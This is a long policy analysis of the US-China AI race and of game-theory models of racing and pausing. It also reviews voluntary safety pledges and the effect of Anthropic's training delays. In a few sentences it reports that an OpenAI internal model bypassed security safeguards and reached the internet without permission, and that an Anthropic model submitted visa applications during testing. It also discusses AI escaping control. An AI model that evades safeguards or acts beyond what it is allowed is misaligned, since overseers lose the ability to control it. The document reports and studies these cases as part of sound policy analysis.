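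CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, but some analysts valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that neither country should have illusions about their differences. Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

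Trump and Xi still disagreed over chips and export controls when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

The day after this meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also described the agreement more broadly, as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes. The broad version would put a person in charge of every armed drone, while the narrow one could let drones choose their own targets once a general had ordered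 the operation. Even the narrow version goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. The understanding would be much harder to verify than a limit on training. An inspector can count chips in a building, but whether a weapon waits for human approval depends on software that its owner can change in minutes. Even honest compliance could leave humans with little control if an officer had three seconds to approve the computer's recommendation. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

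### Agreeing on safety without agreeing on speed

Some analysts think these modest talks are the right kind. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du accept that neither country will slow down, because each fears the other would pull ahead. They argue that the United States can still gain from cooperating on safety without trusting China or sharing its frontier models. An AI-enabled cyberattack could spread to both countries through other countries, shared software and supply chains, so each has its own reason to help contain it.

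The argument is sound for incidents of that kind. An agreement can survive some cheating when each party benefits from its own compliance. If the United States warns China about a runaway AI agent, it helps stop an agent that might otherwise damage American systems, even if China later fails to give a warning in return. By contrast, the United States loses ground if it slows down and China doesn't.

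This view matches the Trump administration's policy fairly well. Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and in the same interview he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The view also suits Xi, who can call for safeguards without accepting a limit on Chinese laboratories.

Cooperation can still fail on these easier subjects. Zhang and Du note that whoever reports a failure makes everyone else safer but bears the burden of reporting, and may expose weaknesses that attackers can use. The September channel lets each government decide what to report, and a government may not even know about a failure that a company has kept secret. Better domestic reporting rules in both countries would therefore make the channel more useful, and each country could adopt them without the other's consent.

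Safety cooperation would not address the fear that AI is improving faster than researchers can learn to control it. Two countries could promptly warn each other about every accident while both raced to build a system that neither could control. Supporters of a treaty can still back safety talks as a first stage, because inspectors would need agreed definitions and tests, and officials who knew whom to call. The talks could lead further if both governments investigated a serious incident and concluded that speed was part of the problem, but years of handling minor incidents well might convince them that they could manage without a limit.

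## Why a race discourages safety, and when it does not

The four positions rest partly on different beliefs about races, such as whether a lead leaves room for caution and whether one country can be careful alone without falling too far behind. Formal models show which assumptions each belief requires, though they can't predict what a government will do. In these models, each competitor chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The solution is an equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

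### One race, one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster that harms every team.

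A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The range of abilities, μ, determines how much ability matters compared with cutting corners, because dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's ability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

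- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely to fail. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = μ/(ne), or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

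With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, but it would be 0.5 if both were completely careful. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. Adding a third team at full enmity lowers safety to 0.33, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates.

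*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can therefore sometimes reduce the danger, which creates a conflict for a government that also wants competition to keep prices down.

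### How much caution a lead allows

If every team knows every other team's ability, only the best two teams matter, the leader and a follower that is behind by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth roughly s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can be sure of staying ahead only if it keeps its safety level at or below Δ/e.

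A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a fully hostile rival chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival is half as averse to losing, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4. A lead at least as large as e, the measure of how averse the rival is to losing, allows complete safety.

This supports Amodei's argument that a lead gives time for caution, but it also shows a drawback of his plan. Chip controls may lengthen the American lead while making China more averse to losing. If they doubled both Δ and e, the United States would have no more room for caution than before. The formula measures the lead in ability, so it can't be used to work out how long a pause would be safe from an estimate of the American lead in months.

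### When knowing a rival's ability adds danger

The 2013 paper's most surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster in a two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Range of ability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
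| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know neither their own abilities nor their rivals', because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. Once teams know their own abilities, the weak ones take risks to make up for being behind. If they also know each other's abilities, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety decides who wins. Whether it helps for rivals to know each other's abilities depends on the values used, as the last two rows show.

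This seems to be only a weak argument against the transparency that British ministers and others want from AI companies, because their principles ask developers to disclose risks and incidents, from which a rival learns little about how close the race is. The loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 are closer to the information in the model, since two companies that learn they are level may each skip a month of testing. A regulator could limit this danger by publishing incident reports while keeping detailed capability figures confidential.

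Armstrong and his co-authors also assumed that the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). In their model, the competitor with the higher score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × gap)), where gap is the difference in scores and m is how decisive the race is. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 88 per cent of the time if m is 10. A more decisive race is generally more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to raise a competitor's chance of winning.

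Luck also changes the effect of information. In a simulation with high enmity, public knowledge of abilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when m was above about 6. At that level, a gap of 0.2 gives the leader a 77 per cent chance of winning. When luck mattered more, public knowledge made the race safer, partly because it stopped competitors from taking risks when they wrongly believed they were behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed Soviet boasts that Washington could not verify.

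They expect races to become more decisive as progress becomes more predictable. AI developers can now forecast some of the gains from extra compute, which suggests that decisiveness (m) has risen since 2013, though nobody has measured it. The warning about capability figures may therefore be more relevant now than when the first model appeared.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It could instead be a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to be careful as long as the other is too. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, and A's comes first in each pair.

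Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Stag hunt:

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A is certain that B will be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma A still races, because racing is worth 4 and being careful is worth 3. In the stag hunt A is careful too. If A instead thinks B will be careful with probability p, being careful in the stag hunt is worth 4p and racing is worth 1 + 2p, so A should be careful when p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, being careful is worth 3p and racing is worth 1 + 3p, so racing is better for any value of p.

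Assurance therefore works only in the stag hunt. Escaping a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, and in this example a penalty of 2 for racing would be enough. A government can impose such a penalty on its own companies but not easily on a rival great power, so a treaty's prospects depend heavily on which game the countries are playing.

### Which game are the competitors playing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). That answer fits a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player would keep going while the others stopped. Amodei said he would prefer such a pause. His answer fits either game, because in both of them everyone prefers mutual care to mutual racing. Neither man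 risked anything by answering, so their answers are only mild evidence of what their companies would do.

Whether a race between countries discourages safety depends on how the modeller values a catastrophe. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country's payoff is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. This result is unsurprising, because the payoff leaves out the main reason to pause, which is the harm from an AI that escapes control. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, includes that harm. In its model, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and cooperation becomes more stable once they believe that the disadvantages of accelerating outweigh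 the advantage of being first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make it possible to calculate how bad a catastrophe has to be. Two states each pause or race towards superintelligence, and a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs C. If the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing and luck plays a fairly small part, their formulas give these results:

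- When C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- When C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt.
- When C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the loser still gets 30 per cent of the prize, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI could therefore make a pause easier to agree on, even if it didn't make the technology safer.

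A gap between the states makes it harder to persuade the follower to pause. If a state trails by slightly more than it would gain by racing, it will join the leader in pausing only when C is above about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of winning. This is a problem for a plan that asks China to cooperate while staying second. The danger may be smaller if the follower is weak. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a less capable follower uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

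Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see AI as dangerous, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. Their evidence consists of expert statements, polls and summits, which show concern but not how a government would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of losing the race. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

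### Does a stag hunt make a treaty easy?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumption behind the usual case for racing also gives states reasons not to race. The assumption is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A technology that could defeat any army would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow the country's government. The paper concludes that rational states should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. This makes the situation a stag hunt, in which each state does best by holding back as long as the others do too.

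Mistrust can cause a race even when a government sees the danger of building a superintelligence. Suppose the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the US doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control. The US will then build, because building is the smaller risk. If inspections reduced the 20 per cent to 5 per cent, it would do better to hold back.

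Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is more than one in nine.

That low figure depends on the assumption that being left behind is hardly worse than racing together. If the winner could dominate the loser, holding back alone might be worth −100, and a race with even odds might be worth about −50. A state would then need to be about 86 per cent confident that its rival was holding back before it did the same. The military advantage that makes the race dangerous also makes it very dangerous to trust a rival wrongly, so a treaty could need strong verification even in a stag hunt.

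Katzke and Futerman expect the risk of inspectors seeing military secrets to be manageable for superintelligence, because they think inspectors could tell it apart from civilian AI. That argument is less convincing for the frontier models of 2026, which companies sell to hospitals and programmers while also using them to build the next models.

### Races without a finish line

The models above mostly treat the race as a single contest, but companies release one AI model after another and can change speed in response to their rivals. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) therefore treats competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions, and finds that risks which accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

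*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no finish line. Two firms can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, while the level of capability that safety researchers can handle rises at speed g, which is less than 1. If the more advanced firm goes above that level, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

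When both firms slow to speed g, each gives up some growth but also avoids some of the harm from its rival's growth, for a net loss of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows while its rival races loses more, (1 − g)α. If the risk is below the first figure, the firms race. If it is above the second, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing by both firms is not. In between, either outcome is possible, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

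With α = 2 and β = 1, for example, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 when g is 0.5, but only 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because firms don't have to slow down as much. The model includes only lost profits, so firms that also cared about harm to the public would slow down at lower levels of risk.

Secrecy has the opposite effect here from the one in the 2013 model. A firm that can hide a new model for a while can build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms cannot sustain pacing if that delay is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could help by revealing internal progress earlier. Their result also suggests that compulsory testing before release could make companies more suspicious of one another by keeping finished models out of public view for longer, unless the evaluators told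 rivals what was in development.

The two results about information are compatible. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so learning about a rival can tempt it to reduce safety but can't help it keep an agreement. When competitors can respond to each other, information lets each slow down on condition that the other does. Publishing a capability figure once, with no agreement in place, is closer to the first case, while continuously monitoring an agreed pace is closer to the second.

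Even when firms monitor each other continuously, competition can prolong dangerous development. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops developing AI cannot restart, and the danger comes from developing AI, not from using it. In one example with a moderately strong contest for market share, each firm sees at once when the other stops, yet they develop for between 1.9 and 3.5 units of time before stopping, compared with 1.0 if market shares are fixed. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster strikes.

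Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that with little trust, firms race to disaster no matter how good the monitoring is. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. This problem disappears once detection is fast enough. A government setting up inspections should therefore be wary of a system that reports violations only months later.

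Experiments could show whether real people behave as these models assume. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models played a repeated race that researchers had previously run with people. A safe move advanced a company by 1. An unsafe move advanced it by 1.5 but raised its chance of losing everything at the end of the race, which lasted nine rounds on average. The language models followed extreme policies, while the human players varied more, which is a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for executives or ministers. We can also learn little about shared disasters from this game, because a reckless company endangered only itself.

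### Assumptions that fail in practice

Real AI races rarely have a single winner. Several companies have profitable frontier models, so second place is worth a good deal, which in the 2013 model lowers enmity and increases safety. But the losers can then cause disasters too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to include this risk, competitors became less careful, since each depended partly on the other's precautions. At full enmity, when neither state knows its own ability and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, each state chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner could cause a disaster, unless it would have been completely careful in that case. It is unclear which effect is larger.

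The race may also have a finish line. Companies can reward and punish each other's conduct only while the race continues. If recursive self-improvement gave one developer a lead that nobody could reverse, the last stretch would look like the single contest in the 2013 model. Agreements that had worked for years could then fail when they mattered most, because a company about to win would have little to fear from its rivals' retaliation.

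Safety work also doesn't always slow development. A reader on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *ai arms race*, suggested that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. The brief American ban on two of Anthropic's models showed that weak safeguards can cost a company sales, and a business won't give an AI agent access to its accounts if the agent ignores instructions. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to fix faults that customers or regulators notice. Models of an AI race are more accurate for faults that stay hidden until a system is much more powerful, because precautions against those faults take time and bring in no revenue.

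Most of these models also assume that competitors agree about the danger. A leader who dismisses it, as President Trump did in September 2026, will race however trustworthy the rival is, because that leader is playing a prisoner's dilemma even if the rival is playing a stag hunt. Evidence about the danger might change that leader's mind where inspections can't, which is a reason for the two governments to share test results and incident reports before they try to agree on a pace.

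## Whether voluntary commitments have slowed developers

A company can keep a pledge without changing its behaviour if it already planned to do what it pledged. To judge a pledge's effect, one has to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the pledge. Nobody can observe that alternative, but the timing of a decision and the reasons executives give for it are often informative.

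### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 was a request, so no company broke a promise by ignoring it. Its signatories wanted a pause that covered every key developer and that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Over the next six months, Google announced that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4 on most standard tests, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI.

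OpenAI's case is less clear. In April 2023 Altman said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so for at least part of the six months OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked. But Altman also complained that the letter lacked technical nuance, and gave no sign that it had affected the schedule. Simply counting the companies that held back might therefore have credited the letter with a partial success it did not cause.

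The letter may have had more effect on politicians. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety that November, though the popularity of ChatGPT would probably have drawn ministers' attention to AI anyway.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made eight promises to President Biden's White House, none of which concerned how fast they developed AI. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release with help from outsiders, to protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do.

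The best study of compliance is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

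The marks depend on what companies disclose, so a zero may mean that a company had poor security or that it kept good security secret to avoid helping thieves. High marks may reflect practices that predate the commitments. OpenAI, for example, had brought in outside testers for GPT-4 months before it promised such testing.

The commitments that companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below an intolerable level. The principles of autumn 2026 lack such a trigger for stopping, but under the Seoul commitments each company would define the intolerable level for itself.

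Several companies missed the deadline, and xAI met it only with a draft. By late 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos, 2025) scored the frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

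These scores measure companies against a stricter standard than the Seoul promise, so a low score does not show that a company broke that promise. But almost none of the companies had specified a level of capability at which they would pause development, and without one, a promise to stop at a threshold has little force.

### Companies that rewrote their conditions

Anthropic had published a policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable before the matching safeguards were ready. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the commitment to hold back even if competitors did not. It separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of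 catastrophe significant.

Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead. The company also said that it had been hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped. In place of the old commitment, it promised regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases.

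OpenAI had made a smaller change in the same direction in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The company could now relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that circumstances had changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment.

Both companies had made their caution depend partly on their rivals, as most models of a race would predict. Anthropic gave a serious reason, that a laboratory that stops alone may lose its influence without making anyone safer. But that reason already applied in 2023, when Anthropic made the commitment. A rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely much on a promise that the company making it may withdraw as the drawbacks become clear. The policy was at least specific enough for outsiders to notice the change, whereas a company could abandon a commitment as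 vague as "prudence at the frontier" without changing the text.

A condition would be harder to rewrite if outside auditors made the decision. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this would be enough. In the scheme Westover criticises, a company has to convince auditors that its model is safe, and halt development if it can't. But nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue, and Westover expects that companies would carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Auditors with legal protection might prove tougher than Westover forecasts, though the forecast is more plausible for voluntary schemes, in which the company chooses the auditor.

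### What slowed companies in 2026

Developers did slow some of their work in 2026, though mostly not because of a pledge. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). In both cases, OpenAI was reacting to a failure it could see. That is reassuring about visible failures, but reacting afterwards offers no protection against a first failure too large to recover from.

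Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step. Adler wanted pacing that was predictable and verifiable across the whole frontier. Adler also thought companies were still not using the extra time to build serious preventative controls.

Anthropic's decision in November was different because no incident prompted it. The company judged that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

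Going by Amodei's account, no published pledge required the delay. The old scaling policy may still have had some influence, because it would have called for waiting until safeguards were ready, and a company that has planned around that idea for three years may find it easier to act on. Anthropic may also have given up less than it seemed to. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That is a fair answer if the company lied outright, but employees may not know whether a schedule would have slipped for ordinary reasons. An evaluator with access to the company's plans from before the decision could check this.

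Anthropic also committed to waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. This restricts the company's internal work, unlike a delay to a public release. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

### How six weeks became two or three days

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, put Anthropic's decisions into its model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, which it says is probably a slight underestimate.

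The number is small because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research. During the six weeks, its engineers can keep looking for better training methods and improving existing models, and they can apply whatever they have found when pretraining starts in January. Delaying training therefore builds up a stock of improvements that go into the next run together, which annawang (2026) calls an "algorithmic overhang" in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

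The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers during the delay. This loss can be small, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the new model would make research 6 per cent faster than the old one does. During the six-week delay, the researchers do 42 days' work at the old speed. With the new model, they would have done it in 42 ÷ 1.06, or about 39.6 days, so the delay sets them back about 2.4 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the same delay would set them back 21 days.

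If progress depended mainly on large pretraining runs, and little useful research could happen between them, the estimate would be wrong and a six-week delay would set progress back nearly six weeks. The evidence that Kaplan published in December suggests otherwise, because much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also lists advances outside pretraining among the problems with OpenAI's suggested limit. The conclusion that the delay sets progress back by much less than six weeks is more reliable than the exact figure of 2 to 3 days.

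The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it would apply to each new frontier model, including later ones that contribute more to research. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI means artificial superintelligence). The table compares their results with Lifland's. All the figures assume that the wait stays in place as AI does more of the research.

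| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Research also continues during these waits, using the best model the company already has in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing would provide. Amodei wants a future law to require a 60-day wait, though Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days.

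Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changed the proposed speed to 85 km/h after the November essay. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of recursive self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days, even if all research stopped during each wait.

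The AI Futures Project's forecasters want AI research to pause as soon as possible, so they have reason to find Anthropic's steps inadequate, but Lifland calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. The project's estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement to a model.

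Amodei measures the six-week delay against Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, where it is substantial, while the forecasters measure its effect on when dangerous AI arrives, which is negligible. The delay also looks better when judged by its stated purpose, which was to improve security and alignment before the next run. If the model is right, Anthropic gained six weeks for that work and gave up only a few days of progress, so the delay was worthwhile for safety but hardly slowed development.

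### Carrying out the White House accord

The Trump administration had introduced other voluntary measures before the accord of September 2026. Under an executive order that June, companies could give national security agencies up to 30 days to review their most capable models before release, but the agencies gained no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported that it still had not published the framework by 10 September. Until it was published, outsiders could hardly check whether companies were following it.

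The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, began work in October. It first acted after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force told companies to report such behaviour and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", quoted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

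On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

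These dates make the accord easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. But the audits have no deadline. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 31 December, receive no findings for a year and still be on time, and a board committee could satisfy the word "aim" without ever meeting. LaCasse calls the deadlines "binding", but Stan describes the pledges as voluntary. The Semafor report that LaCasse relies on also calls the accord "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). "Voluntary" is more accurate, because there is no known penalty for missing a date.

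Some of this would have happened without the accord. Two weeks before it signed, Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei writes that the evaluators have since begun work. The accord could make more difference at a company that had no such plans.

By early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The obvious body to monitor them is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the small Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

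ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a weak institution. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

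Critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. Both may be right, since a better-funded centre could run more tests and publish none of the results. Publishing results matters more than whom the centre reports to, because outsiders who can read them can judge whether politics has affected them. While the centre publishes nothing, the public has to rely largely on auditors the companies hire.

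### Effects on testing and disclosure

Pledges have improved testing and disclosure more than they have slowed development. Twelve companies published frameworks after Seoul, and some probably would not have done so without a deadline and the risk of embarrassment at a summit. A framework can also change how a company releases a model. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help to someone making a biological weapon, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards its scaling policy set out for that case. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed the policy's security standard to exclude some insider threats.

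The disclosures of 2026 were more detailed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside organisation's account of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which anyone setting a pace would need to know. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and to list which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know roughly how much they can't see, which they would not learn from a company's own report.

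Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Disclosure conflicts with slowing AI development here, because a full explanation of how one company doubled its research speed would help others do the same. Removing the information would also suit a company that simply wanted to keep its methods secret. An evaluator could avoid the conflict by giving the full evidence to a government body and a summary to the public, provided people trusted that body.

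### Pledges as preparation for law

Defenders of voluntary commitments can accept most of this record and still argue that pledges work slowly, by preparing the way for laws. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures this way, as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". In this account, companies try a practice, its faults become visible, and legislators then require a version that works.

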